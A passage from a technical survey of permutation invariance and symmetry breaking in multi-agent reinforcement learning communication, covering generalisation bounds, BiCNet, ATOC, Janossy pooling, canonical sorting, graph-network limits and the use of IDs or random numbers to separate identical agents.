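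*Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) gets the same property from a transformer, the attention-based network behind language models. Transformers usually add a position embedding to each input to mark its place in the list. The paper's encoder omits these embeddings, and pooling then produces a team value and a shared summary that don't depend on agent order. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that if embeddings belong to slots, an agent that moves to another slot gets a different embedding, and the policy is no longer equivariant.

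### Why a built-in symmetry needs fewer examples

Suppose a receiver has to learn a weighted sum of d messages, each a single number, from n noisy examples, and the correct weights are all equal. Least squares, the standard method for fitting weights, partly fits the noise and returns unequal weights such as 2.1, 1.8 and 2.4. Replacing each of them with their average, 2.1, makes the receiver invariant. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculate how much this lowers the expected squared error on new data. If n is larger than d + 1 and the messages follow a normal distribution, the gain is

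σ² × (d − 1) / (n − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The factor d − 1 is the number of independent ways in which d weights can differ from one another. With ten messages and a noise variance of 1, the gain is 1 for 20 examples, 0.09 for 110 and 0.009 for 1,010. Invariance therefore helps most when data are scarce.

The proof splits any predictor into an invariant part and a remainder that averages to zero over all orderings. If the true function is invariant and every ordering of an input is equally likely, the remainder can only add error. This step also holds for neural networks, but the formula holds only for linear predictors.

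Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks*, study neural networks directly. They prove an upper bound on the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its expected error on new ones. An invariant network needs to learn only one ordering of each input, such as the sorted one. With three messages between 0 and 1, the sorted lists fill a sixth of the cube of possible inputs, and with n messages they fill 1/n! of the space. For m examples and a constant C, the bound is

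√(C / (n! × m^(2/n))) + √(2 log(1/2ε) / m)

and it holds with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The factor n! makes the first term about 1,900 times smaller for ten messages. However, that term shrinks slowly as data accumulate, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples.

Sannai and colleagues treat the second term as negligible, but it can dominate the bound. For 100 inputs and 9,843 examples, they put the first term at about 10⁻¹⁵⁶. With ε = 0.05, the second is about 0.02, and symmetry does not reduce it. An upper bound also doesn't prove that an invariant network beats an ordinary one on a given task. Elesedy and Zaidi make this objection to earlier bounds, since ordinary training might find a nearly invariant solution anyway.

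Both results assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Agents learn from games they play themselves, and the games change as the agents improve, so the formulas don't predict how much PIC or HPN should gain.

### When the true function depends on order

The gain from permutation invariance can vanish or turn into a loss if order matters. Suppose a receiver gets two independent messages with variance 1, and the correct output is the first one because the leader's message always comes first. The best invariant answer is the average of the two, which has a mean squared error of 0.5 no matter how much data the receiver has.

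Elesedy and Zaidi's calculation extends to this case. Averaging the fitted weights still removes some noise, but it adds the error of 0.5. With a noise variance of 1 and n examples, the net gain is 1/(n − 3) − 0.5. With four examples, the invariant receiver is still better by 0.5, even though its assumption is wrong. With five, the two receivers are equal, and with six or more the ordinary one is better.

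The designer can avoid this loss by marking the leader's message, much as PIC marks an agent's type. The receiver can then give the marked message a weight of 1 and the other 0, wherever they appear in the list.

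## BiCNet and ATOC: agents that read messages in a fixed sequence

If the leader's message always comes first, a network can recognise it by its position in the list. Some designers rely on this and have their networks read the team in a fixed order, so that an agent's position gives information about its role. BiCNet and ATOC are two influential systems of this kind. Morris and colleagues count neither as permutation invariant, because both combine messages with recurrent networks.

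### Reading teammates one after another

A recurrent network updates its internal state with each message it reads, and the last state serves as the summary.

Suppose the state starts at 0 and the update is half the old state plus the new message. The messages 2, 5, 1 give the states 2, then 1 + 5 = 6, then 3 + 1 = 4. In the order 5, 1, 2, the same messages give 5, 3.5 and 3.75. The last message has a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2 and the first 1/4, whatever they contain. An LSTM's gates adjust how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new message to add, so its weights also depend on content, but a message's position in the sequence still matters.

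A recurrent network can learn to ignore order, but its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, if the update keeps the whole old state, the final state is the sum, 8, for every order.

In a single pass, the first agent in the list would receive nothing from the others. A bidirectional network therefore reads the list from both ends, and each agent uses the two states at its own place. With the half-state update, the agents get these pairs, with the forward state first:

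| Order of the list | Agent sending 2 | Agent sending 5 | Agent sending 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 1 | 2 and 4.75 | 6 and 5.5 | 4 and 1 |
| 5, 1, 2 | 3.75 and 2 | 5 and 6 | 3.5 and 2 |

An equivariant network would give each agent the same pair in both rows.

### BiCNet's case for a fixed order

*Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (Peng, Wen et al., 2017) introduced BiCNet, which connects the agents in a StarCraft battle with bidirectional recurrent networks. One network chooses actions and another serves as the critic. Training signals from each agent's reward flow back along the chain of agents to all the others.

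Peng and colleagues had two objections to CommNet. The first is that its full symmetry makes it unsuitable for teams with different types of agent. This is a weak argument for a fixed order, because BiCNet handles different types by sharing weights only among units of the same type, not through the order. An invariant network could do that too, or it could add a type label to each agent's data, as PIC does.

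The second objection concerns ties between equally good joint actions. Suppose two identical marines face two identical enemies, and one shot kills either enemy. The marines should pick different targets, but it doesn't matter who takes which. If both send the message 1, an average gives them identical inputs. The recurrent network gives the first marine the states 1 and 1.5 and the second 1.5 and 1, so the policy can learn to shoot the left enemy when it receives the first pair and the right enemy when it receives the second. Peng and colleagues write that fixing the order maintains "certain social conventions and roles", which helps to settle such ties.

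### BiCNet's results

Peng and colleagues tested BiCNet against the game's built-in opponent. The table gives the percentage of 100 test games won. Marines, zerglings and wraiths are types of unit. The independent agents exchange no information, and the fully connected network controls the whole team at once.

| Battle | Independent | Fully connected | CommNet | BiCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 marines against 30 zerglings | 94 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
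| 5 marines against 5 marines | 31 | 8 | 95 | 92 |
| 15 marines against 16 marines | 59 | 44 | 68 | 71 |
| 10 marines against 13 zerglings | 52 | 43 | 44 | 64 |
| 15 wraiths against 17 wraiths | 31 | 46 | 47 | 53 |

Each win rate comes from 100 games, so the difference between two mid-range win rates has a standard error of about 7 points. BiCNet's lead over CommNet is clearly larger than that only in the fourth battle, where it is 20 points. In that battle GMEZO, a method in which each agent's action depends directly on the actions of others, won 57% of its games.

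Peng and colleagues also ran a guessing game in which order is irrelevant. Each agent sees one random number between −10 and 10 and has to guess the sum of the team's numbers. With five agents, the average error was 0.52 for BiCNet and 0.57 for CommNet. With 20 agents, it was 3.12 for BiCNet and 3.88 for CommNet.

A bidirectional network can solve this game exactly with the update that keeps the whole old state. For the numbers 2, 5 and 1, the middle agent's forward state is 7 and its backward state is 6. Both states include the agent's own 5, so adding them and subtracting 5 gives the total, 8. In a version with three agents, the value that the second agent passed to the third did rise with the sum of the first two numbers.

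BiCNet and CommNet had the same inputs, actions and training procedure in these tests, but they differ in more than their sensitivity to message order. CommNet gives every teammate equal weight, while BiCNet passes the messages through a trainable update that can weigh them by content. Separating the two effects would require training a second BiCNet with the agents in a new random order in every game.

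### ATOC: small groups that talk when it helps

Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, designed ATOC for large teams, in which most messages are irrelevant to most agents. An agent communicates in four steps:

1. It encodes its observation and its intended action in a vector of 128 numbers.
2. Every 15 time steps, an attention unit, which is a small network, estimates from this vector whether communication would help. If so, the agent becomes an initiator.
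3. The initiator forms a group with a limited number of agents that it can see. It prefers agents that are still free, then members of other groups, then other initiators, and picks the nearest within each category. The group lasts for 15 steps.
4. A bidirectional LSTM reads the group's vectors in sequence and returns a new vector to each member, which uses it together with its own vector to choose an action.

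ATOC's attention unit determines only whether an agent communicates, and doesn't weigh messages as attention in TarMAC does. The unit learns to predict the difference between the critic's estimates of how good the group's actions are with and without communication.

Jiang and Lu note that a designer can fix the agents' positions in the LSTM's sequence to assign roles or to accommodate different types of agent. Groups in ATOC also communicate in order. An agent that belongs to two groups talks to one first and takes its updated vector to the other, so in that step information passes from the first group to the second but not back.

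### ATOC's results

In the main test, 50 agents had to spread out over 50 landmarks without colliding. Each agent saw only the three nearest agents and four landmarks. Jiang and Lu then ran the trained networks on 100 agents and 100 landmarks without further training. DDPG uses the same learning method as ATOC but has no communication.

| System | Landmarks covered, 50 agents | Collisions, 50 agents | Landmarks covered, 100 agents | Collisions, 100 agents |
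|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOC | 92% | 13 | 89% | 28 |
| DDPG | 22% | 32 | 25% | 53 |
| CommNet | 12% | 59 | 17% | 68 |
| BiCNet | 16% | 51 | 9% | 91 |

In a second task, 50 agents pushed a heavy ball to a target. The normalised reward was 0.95 for ATOC, 0.77 for BiCNet, 0.71 for CommNet and 0.50 for DDPG.

ATOC's lead probably has little to do with order. Its agents communicate with a few neighbours when the attention unit triggers it, while CommNet and BiCNet agents communicate with the whole team constantly. In the landmark task, DDPG agents, which don't communicate, did better than both, which suggests that messages from 49 teammates hurt performance more than they helped. Jiang and Lu also credit the selective communication. They don't report a version of ATOC that keeps the groups but averages the vectors, which would show what the LSTM adds.

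BiCNet and CommNet performed similarly in a test with 50 agents, even though only BiCNet reads agents in sequence. The test also differed from the setting Peng and colleagues designed BiCNet for, in which agents share a view of the whole battle.

### When agents leave, join or swap places

The half-state update shows what happens to a fixed sequence when the team changes. The last column gives the plain sum for comparison.

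| Change | Messages | Recurrent network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5, 1 | 4 | 8 |
| The sender of 5 leaves | 2, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A newcomer at the front sends 0 | 0, 2, 5, 1 | 4 | 8 |
| A newcomer at the end sends 0 | 2, 5, 1, 0 | 2 | 8 |
| The first two agents swap places | 5, 2, 1 | 3.25 | 8 |

When the sender of 5 leaves, the weight of the first message doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, although its sender has done nothing. If a newcomer with nothing to report joins at the end, the result is halved. In StarCraft, units die throughout a battle. If the program closes the gap that a dead unit leaves in the list, every later unit moves up one place and takes on a role that another unit had in training.

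Peng and colleagues expected a BiCNet trained on a small team, typically of three, to work in larger ones. In Jiang and Lu's test, however, BiCNet's performance dropped more than any other system's when the team doubled to 100 agents. All the systems had more collisions because the space was more crowded, but BiCNet's coverage also fell by almost half.

*Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* directly measures the effect of reordering in a transformer that controls three agents. The network adds trained vectors to each agent's data to mark its ID and its place in the list. When the researchers shuffled the list without moving the agents, about half of the agents' preferred actions changed.

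They then trained with a penalty for order sensitivity, which cut the share of changed actions to about 20%. But all three agents now chose the same action in 74% of time steps, up from 19%. With four agents, the same penalty made all of them choose the same action at every step. Such a team passes any test of order sensitivity, because reordering identical actions changes nothing. The four-agent result comes from a single training run, but it shows that a penalty for order sensitivity can also remove useful differences between agents.

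### Acting in a fixed order

A fixed order can also determine who decides first. In the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), a central network chooses the agents' actions one after another, taking the earlier choices into account. This settles ties because later agents can adapt to earlier ones, but the result can depend on who goes first.

*Bridging MARL to SARL* illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The team gets 100 if both choose B and 1 if both choose A. It loses 100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A, and otherwise gets 0. Suppose agent 1 goes first and agent 2, still untrained, picks at random. Agent 1 then gets an average of 0.5 for A and 0 for B. A single loss of 100 early in training can make agent 1 stop choosing B permanently, leaving the team with a reward of 1.

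If agent 2 goes first and agent 1 picks at random, agent 2 averages −49.5 when it picks A and 50 when it picks B. Training then pushes agent 2 towards B straight away, and agent 1 can follow.

*AOAD-MAT* (2025) therefore has the network learn the order of decisions. *Bridging MARL to SARL* objects that searching among n! possible orders makes learning much harder. In its system, all the agents choose their actions at the same time, guided by one shared summary.

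### Averaging over orderings

A designer can also keep the recurrent network and remove its dependence on order from outside. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, run an order-sensitive function f on every ordering of the inputs and average the results:

F(x) = (1/n!) × (sum of f(σ·x) over all orderings σ)

Reordering the inputs only reorders the terms of the sum, so F is permutation invariant for any f. In the running example, the six orderings of 2, 5 and 1 give 3.25, 3.75, 4, 4.75, 6 and 6.25, which average about 4.67. Wagstaff and colleagues point out that this scheme can represent every permutation-invariant function, since f can be the target function itself.

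Averaging over every ordering takes n! runs of the network for each decision, which is too many for all but small teams, so Murphy and colleagues propose versions that need less computation. One averages over a random sample of orderings, much as some users of language models take a majority vote over shuffled answer options. In the running example, a single random ordering typically differs from the true average by about 1.1, and the mean of 20 orderings differs by about 0.25. The output is therefore only approximately invariant, and it can vary from run to run.

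Training with one random ordering per example also changes what the network learns. Suppose the correct answer in the running example is 4.67. The average of the results over all six orderings has no error, but the squared errors of the six separate results average 1.26. Training on single orderings lowers this average squared error, which pushes the network to give similar results for all orderings.

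This worked well when Murphy and colleagues trained a GRU to find the difference between the largest and smallest of five whole numbers. The GRU gave the exact answer in 98% of cases with one ordering at test time and in 99% with 20 orderings. A Deep Sets network got 4% right when the step after the sum was a single linear layer, and 97% when that step was a larger network.

Another version that needs less computation applies f to every ordered group of k messages and averages the results, which makes the output exactly invariant to message order. With pairs, ten messages need only 90 runs of f. With k = 1, the method reduces to Deep Sets. Larger groups let f compare messages directly, though they didn't always help. With the larger network after the average, accuracy on the same task was 97% for both single numbers and pairs, but 93% for groups of three.

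Averaging over all orderings also removes the convention that Peng and colleagues wanted. In the example with two marines, one marine has states 1 and 1.5, and the other has 1.5 and 1. Averaging over both orders gives both marines 1.25 for each state, so they are tied again.

### Sorting messages before reading them

If the messages are sorted into a standard order, the network has to run only once. In the running example, reading the smallest message first always gives 6.25. When the messages are vectors, the designer has to choose a key, a number computed from each message that determines its place in the order.

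The robots in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Chen and How, 2019) exchange no messages. Each robot feeds an LSTM the position, speed and size of every nearby agent in order of distance, with the closest agent last so that it has the most influence on the final state.

They also tested how much the order matters by training the same network with three sorting rules: closest agent last, closest agent first, and by time to collision. Each version trained with two to four agents and then with up to ten. When the teams grew, the reward dropped substantially with the closest agent first and hardly at all with the closest agent last, but all three versions reached similar rewards in the end.

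The half-state update may explain this. If the closest agent comes last, additional distant agents join at the front and leave the other agents' weights unchanged, whereas if it comes first, every additional agent halves the closest agent's weight. With a suitable order, reading in sequence can scale well. In ten trials with 40 agents, four times the largest number in training, 395 of the 400 agents reached their goals.

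Sorting does not fix the order of messages whose sort keys are equal. Suppose each message contains a distance and a value, and the network reads the values with the farthest sender first. Two senders are both 3 metres away, and their values are 5 and 1. A typical sorting routine leaves tied items in their arrival order, so the result is 3.5 or 5.5 depending on which message was listed first.

A second sort key can break ties. Everett and colleagues needed one when sorting agents by time to collision, which is infinite for every agent that isn't on a collision course. They broke ties by distance and then by a position coordinate.

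Tie-breaking doesn't prevent the output from jumping when two keys swap order. If the sender of 1 is 3.01 metres away and the sender of 5 is 3 metres away, the network reads 1 and then 5, and ends at 5.5. If the sender of 1 moves two centimetres closer, the order flips and the result drops to 3.5. Sensor noise alone could cause this. Everett and colleagues saw a similar effect in an earlier system that considered only the three closest agents. In symmetrical scenes, tiny numerical differences changed which agents counted as closest, and therefore the actions.

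In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove that a better sorting key cannot solve this. Sorting single numbers is continuous, but when messages have two or more entries, every rule for choosing one standard order has jumps. They also show that an equally weighted average over orderings avoids jumps in general only if it includes all n! of them.

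Their remedy is a weighted average over orderings. The weights depend on the messages, so an ordering's weight can fall gradually to zero as two keys approach each other. If no two messages are identical, n messages with d entries each need at most (n − 1) × d orderings. For ten messages of 64 numbers, that is at most 576 orderings instead of 3,628,800, though still far more than one.

Sorting can also make learning harder. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) compares how many samples are needed to have one close to every possible input, using either an invariant network or lists sorted by the first entry, with later entries breaking ties. For ten messages of two numbers between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.25 in each number, sorted lists need at least 2,048 samples, while an invariant network needs at most 286. For 20 messages, sorted lists need at least 2,097,152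 and an invariant network needs at most 1,771.

The gap arises because messages with nearly equal first entries can appear in almost any order after sorting. Sorting along a Hilbert curve, which winds through the whole space and mostly keeps nearby points together, avoids this exponential growth. Sverdlov and colleagues caution that their bounds on prediction error may not be tight, but averaging over orderings also beat sorting in several of their experiments.

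## Identical agents that must act differently

BiCNet's fixed reading order lets two identical marines pick different targets, but the result depends on the order in which the program lists the agents. Morris and colleagues looked for ways to tell identical agents apart while still treating their messages as an unordered collection. They first worked out when ordinary pooling fails.

### Many protocols as one graph network

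They describe a communicating team as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents that exchange messages at the current time step. A node's label starts out as the agent's observation. A graph neural network then updates the labels in several rounds:

new label of i = update(label of i, aggregate(labels of i's neighbours), readout(labels of all agents))

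All agents use the same three functions, and the aggregation and the readout are permutation invariant. After the last round, each agent passes its label to a policy network that chooses its action. Morris and colleagues call this design a graph decision network. If the agents also share the weights of the policy network, that network is one more update. Choosing the team's actions is then equivalent to labelling the nodes of a graph, so the known limits of graph networks apply.

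The framework also covers agents with memory, because a recurrent network's state can count as part of the observation. It covers agents of different types if the observation includes the agent's type.

CommNet connects every agent to every other and averages their messages. TarMAC has the same connections but uses a weighted average, and IC3Net removes the connections of agents that stay silent. MAGIC learns which agents to connect, and DGN connects agents that are close together. BiCNet and ATOC don't fit the framework because they read messages in sequence. Morris and colleagues also leave out RIAL, DIAL, ETCNet and SchedNet, which have a fixed message-passing structure.

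### Why equal observations lead to equal actions

Suppose two connected drones have the same observation o, and one should go left and the other right. Let f be the team's network, and let f(o, o) = (a, b).

1. Swap the drones. The input is still (o, o), so the output is still (a, b).
2. Because f is equivariant, swapping the inputs must swap the outputs, which gives (b, a).
3. Therefore (a, b) = (b, a), and a = b.

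Extra rounds of messages don't help. Both drones start with the same label, receive the same message and apply the same update, so their labels stay equal after every round. This is true for any weights, so more training can't help either.

The outputs a and b are usually action probabilities. If each drone independently goes left with probability p, they take opposite actions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If they act greedily, meaning that they always take the most probable action, they never split up. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give the general limit. When N agents sample independently from one distribution over K options, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

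(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).

For four drones and four directions, that is 9%.

In larger teams, the theorem depends on which agents have equivalent places in the graph. Two agents are in the same orbit if some relabelling of the team maps one to the other and leaves the edges unchanged. In a chain A–B–C–D, reversing the chain swaps A with D and B with C, so there are two orbits. In a ring, all agents are in one orbit. Morris and colleagues state that agents in the same orbit with equal observations always get equal outputs.

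As worded, the theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose A and D both see an empty field, but B sees a fire and C doesn't. A learns of the fire in the first round and D doesn't, so the network can give them different actions. The relabelling must therefore leave every agent's observation unchanged, not just those of the two agents being compared. The published proof swaps only those two agents, which works for a team of two but not in general, because swapping only A and D in the chain would connect A to C instead of B. With the extra condition, and with the full relabelling in place of the swap, the three steps above prove the theorem for any team.

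*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) contains a control-theory version of the problem. Two agents with identical strategies in a symmetric situation necessarily choose the same action, but a pair of actions is acceptable only if the two differ.

The communication graph doesn't show whether two agents are interchangeable in the task itself. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) therefore defines orbits for the whole game, relabelling the agents together with the states, actions and observations. A relabelling counts as a symmetry if, for every team policy, it moves each agent's expected rewards to the agent that takes its place. Agents in the same orbit have the same structural type. Agents that share a common reward can still differ in type, as they might if only one robot has a gripper.

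### Different graphs that look the same

The other limit is that a graph network of the kind described above gives the same output for some graphs that differ. Suppose six robots with identical observations should push hard if they are connected in one ring of six, and gently if they are connected in two separate rings of three. Equivariance allows this because the two graphs are different, but the network gives the same output for both.

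The reason is its close relationship to the 1-WL test, named after Weisfeiler and Leman, which checks whether two graphs differ by colouring their nodes. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, describes the procedure:

1. Colour each node according to its label, so that equal labels get equal colours.
2. Give each node a new colour based on its current colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours. Two nodes get the same new colour only if both of these match.
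3. Compare how many nodes of each colour the two graphs contain. If the counts differ, the graphs are different. Otherwise, repeat step 2 until the colouring stops splitting nodes into new groups.

*Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2020) uses the two ring arrangements as an example of a pair that the test can't tell apart. The table also includes a line of six robots for comparison.

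| Round | One ring of six | Two rings of three | Line of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 grey | 6 grey | 6 grey |
| 1 | 6 blue | 6 blue | 4 blue, 2 red |

The test colours a grey node blue if it has two grey neighbours and red if it has one. It identifies the line after one round because the line's two ends have only one neighbour each. In both ring arrangements, every blue node has two blue neighbours, so further rounds never distinguish the two arrangements.

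A graph network uses the same information as the test: a node's own label and the multiset of its neighbours' labels. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* proves that such a network can tell two graphs apart only if the test can, and that the network matches the test if its aggregation and readout are injective. A readout over all the robots can't tell the rings apart, because it receives six equal labels in both cases.

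Sato notes that the same thing happens with any two graphs of equal size in which all nodes have the same features and the same number of neighbours. For example, the molecules decaprismane and dodecahedrane each have 20 carbon atoms, and each of these atoms is bonded to three others.

### Unique IDs and random numbers

Morris and colleagues study two remedies, both of which add values to each agent's observation and leave the rest of the network unchanged. One adds a unique ID, a vector with a 1 in that agent's slot and 0 everywhere else. The other adds random numbers, which each agent redraws at every time step.

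Either random numbers or IDs can solve the problem of the two drones. If the drones draw 0.3 and −0.6 and send each other these numbers, they can follow the rule that the drone with the larger number goes left. With IDs, the rule can be that drone 1 goes left.

IDs and random numbers also separate the two ring arrangements. If the robots in the large ring are numbered 1 to 6 in order, robot 1 hears from robots 2 and 6 in the first round. In the second round, robot 2 passes on that it has heard from robots 1 and 3. In a ring of three, robot 1 would already have heard from robot 3 directly, so the ring must have more than three members. Random numbers work just as well as IDs because two robots almost never draw the same one.

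Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, prove that random inputs remove the 1-WL limit. For any invariant function on graphs up to a given size, some network with random inputs approximates the function as closely as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Morris and colleagues extend this result to networks that return one output per agent. They also prove that either remedy lets a network distribute any required set of actions among the agents of an orbit.

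Their proof for noise uses a step-by-step procedure. For example, four drones might need to go north, east, south and west. In each round, the drone with the highest remaining random number takes the next direction on the list and sets its number to zero. This construction needs more rounds than there are agents, and Abboud and colleagues warn that networks built from such general proofs can be very large. The theorems show that suitable networks exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

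The listing order is irrelevant with both remedies, but IDs give each agent a permanent role. Drone 1 always goes left, and if the drones swap IDs, they swap directions too.

With noise, each drone is equally likely to draw the larger number, so each goes left half the time, although they never go the same way. Relabelling the drones doesn't change the probability of any outcome, so the network is equivariant in distribution, even though the drones act differently on any single draw.

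The agents also have to share their random numbers. If each drone chose its action using only its own number, the drones would be sampling actions independently and would again split up at most half the time.

### Drone Scatter

Morris and colleagues tested the remedies on six protocols: CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC, a combination of TarMAC and IC3Net, MAGIC and DGN. They compared each plain protocol with versions that had IDs or noise that filled 25% or 75% of the observation. Agents exchanged four rounds of messages per time step. Each training run's score is its best periodic evaluation result, a choice that favours methods whose performance fluctuates.

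Drone Scatter tests whether identical agents can separate. Four drones search a 20 × 20 field for a hidden target. Each drone sees only the ground directly beneath it and knows its own last action. The drones get a reward for finding the target and for staying far apart. The table gives the mean distance between drones when they act greedily. The observations are too small to test a version with 25% noise.

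| Protocol | Plain | IDs | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 8.85 | 13.28 | 8.59 |
| IC3Net | 7.69 | 14.09 | 11.00 |
| TarMAC | 8.67 | 12.09 | 9.00 |
| TarMAC with IC3Net | 7.28 | 13.51 | 10.87 |
| MAGIC | 6.61 | 12.58 | 7.11 |
| DGN | 3.22 | 4.43 | 3.71 |

IDs gave the largest distance with every protocol. With IC3Net, they also cut the average game length from 13.25 steps to 10.14. Noise clearly helped only the two protocols that use IC3Net.

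The plain drones didn't move as one block, probably because the field isn't uniform. A drone at the fence sees something the others don't, and drones more than 10 cells apart can't communicate, which changes their places in the communication graph.

Identical agents can also come to act differently without IDs or added noise if they choose actions at random and remember them. Suppose two drones each go left or right with probability 1/2, so they choose differently half the time. Each drone then observes its own last action and stores it in its recurrent network. If the actions differed, the drones' internal states now differ too, and they can follow different plans, such as continuing in the direction they first took. The chance that they are still identical after three such choices is 1/8.

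This takes time, so it doesn't help when the first action must differ. It also fails if training makes one action almost certain, since both drones will keep choosing it. And the agents may separate when they should stay together.

Morris and colleagues credit this mechanism for the larger distances that plain protocols reached when drones sampled their actions. IC3Net, for instance, reached 9.11 with sampling and 7.69 without. They describe the gain as consistent, but TarMAC did worse with sampling, reaching 7.45 compared with 8.67 without. Protocols with IDs still did better than those with sampling alone, and IC3Net reached 13.3 with both. Drones that moved purely at random averaged 5.8.

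### Box Pushing and the price of noise

Box Pushing tests the 1-WL limit. Ten robots work on a site with either one large box or two small ones. A small box moves if four attached robots push it in the same direction, while a large box needs eight attached robots, all using a stronger "power move" in the same direction. Attached robots can't see their surroundings and can talk only to the robots next to them. The 1-WL test can't distinguish the communication graphs of the two situations.

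Robots that act at random would move a large box about once in 11 million steps, so Morris and colleagues added expert demonstrations to the training. The table shows the share of boxes cleared, averaged over ten training runs.

| Protocol | Plain | IDs | 25% noise | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.786 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| IC3Net | 0.490 | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.340 |
| TarMAC | 0.629 | 0.578 | 0.679 | 0.662 |
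| TarMAC with IC3Net | 0.558 | 0.596 | 0.643 | 0.458 |
| MAGIC | 0.958 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.975 |
| DGN | 0.603 | 0.756 | 0.957 | 0.958 |

With 25% noise, every protocol did better than its plain version, but only DGN's gain is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the results. Plain MAGIC already cleared 96%, so the robots evidently don't need to identify the box. A recurrent network can learn to alternate normal and power moves, which moves either kind of box every second step. DGN is the only one of the six protocols without a recurrent network, which may be why noise helped it most.

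Noise did much more harm on tasks that don't require this extra ability. In Predator-Prey with five predators on a 10 × 10 grid, CommNet's success rate was 0.88 without noise, 0.48 with 25% noise and 0.19 with 75%. IC3Net's success rate fell only from 0.95 to 0.93 with 25% noise, but dropped to 0.45 with 75%. On a traffic junction with up to ten cars, DGN's score fell from perfect to 0.62 with 25% noise and 0.06 with 75%.

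A likely reason is that the agents have to work out from a sparse reward which of their inputs mean nothing. Abboud and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary supervised learning, where the task was to classify pairs of graphs that the 1-WL test can't separate. A plain graph network can't exceed 50% accuracy on this task. A network with random inputs reached 98%, but it learned more slowly and needed careful tuning.

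Adding IDs generally lowered success rates less than adding noise did. CommNet with IDs succeeded in 91% of the Predator-Prey games, about the same as without them. The main exception was IC3Net on the traffic junction, where IDs lowered the success rate from 97% to 80%. IDs worked better than noise for separating drones, but a small amount of noise worked better for recognising boxes. Morris and colleagues suspect that agents overfit to particular IDs, while noise that changes at every step discourages them from attaching a role to any one agent.

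### Recent ways to break the tie

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, use random numbers to rank the agents. In their network, Diamond Attention, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 at every step, broadcasts it, and ignores teammates with lower numbers. The highest-ranked agent therefore attends only to the tasks, and the others can adapt to the agents ranked above them.

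In one test game, two agents get a reward only if they choose different actions. Six methods with a shared policy scored 0 when the agents acted greedily and 0.5 when they sampled, as the theory predicts. Diamond Attention scored 1.0 both ways. The Multi-Agent Transformer also scored 1.0, because its agents decide in a fixed order.

When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, the score fell back to 0 and 0.5, so randomness alone was not enough. They also prove that if each of n identical agents shares k random bits with the others, the best possible chance that they all choose different actions equals the chance that all n bit strings differ. For two agents this is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so eight bits each give a 99.6% chance of success.

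Learning how to use the ranking can still be difficult. With five agents and five actions, random play earns a reward in only 3.8% of games, and training didn't converge. A network trained with two agents and three actions scored 0 when three agents used it. But in a StarCraft-like battle, Diamond Attention won 50% of games on a larger map than the one it trained on, while the version without the ranking won none. The tradeoff was a lower win rate on the training map, where Diamond Attention won 83% of games and the other methods won all of them.

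Identical agents can sometimes act differently without IDs or random numbers if they observe more. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) gave agents with a shared network a sensor for nearby teammates. When the sensor's range was long enough, the agents could coordinate to pursue different goals. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) cites evidence that even networks with IDs often learn behaviours that are too similar and cope badly with noisy environments.

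Agents from different teams may be unable to work together if their teams learned to break the same tie differently. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two agents gain 1 if they move the same way and lose 1 otherwise. One pair may learn always to go left and another always to go right. Each pair plays perfectly, but an agent from the first pair and one from the second lose every game they play together.

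Copies of the same language model face the same problem when they can't communicate. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, two copies had to take eight targets within ten steps, and they got nothing if both chose the same target. When the copies acted greedily instead of sampling their outputs, they never finished, even with one called "Leader" and the other "Follower". In the main tests, where they sampled, they finished 41% of the time with a standard reasoning prompt and 99% of the time with a prompt that told each copy to work out a division of labour and take the share its role implied. An ID therefore separates agents only if their policy gives each ID a different task.

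*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 13 language models in single-round games against copies of themselves. Games that reward the copies for choosing different actions were the hardest, and several of the smaller models came close to the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well. Since identical agents that sample independently can't reliably choose different actions, these two models must have found some difference between the copies. The copies played as player 1 and player 2, and these labels may have served as IDs, although the paper describes the setting as having no player index.

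## Language-model agents that read messages as text

Most of the agents described so far exchange vectors, but teams of language models exchange text. In a common design called multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Between turns, a program copies the teammates' replies into each model's next prompt. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) uses a prompt that opens with "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents", lists the replies one after another, and asks for an updated answer.

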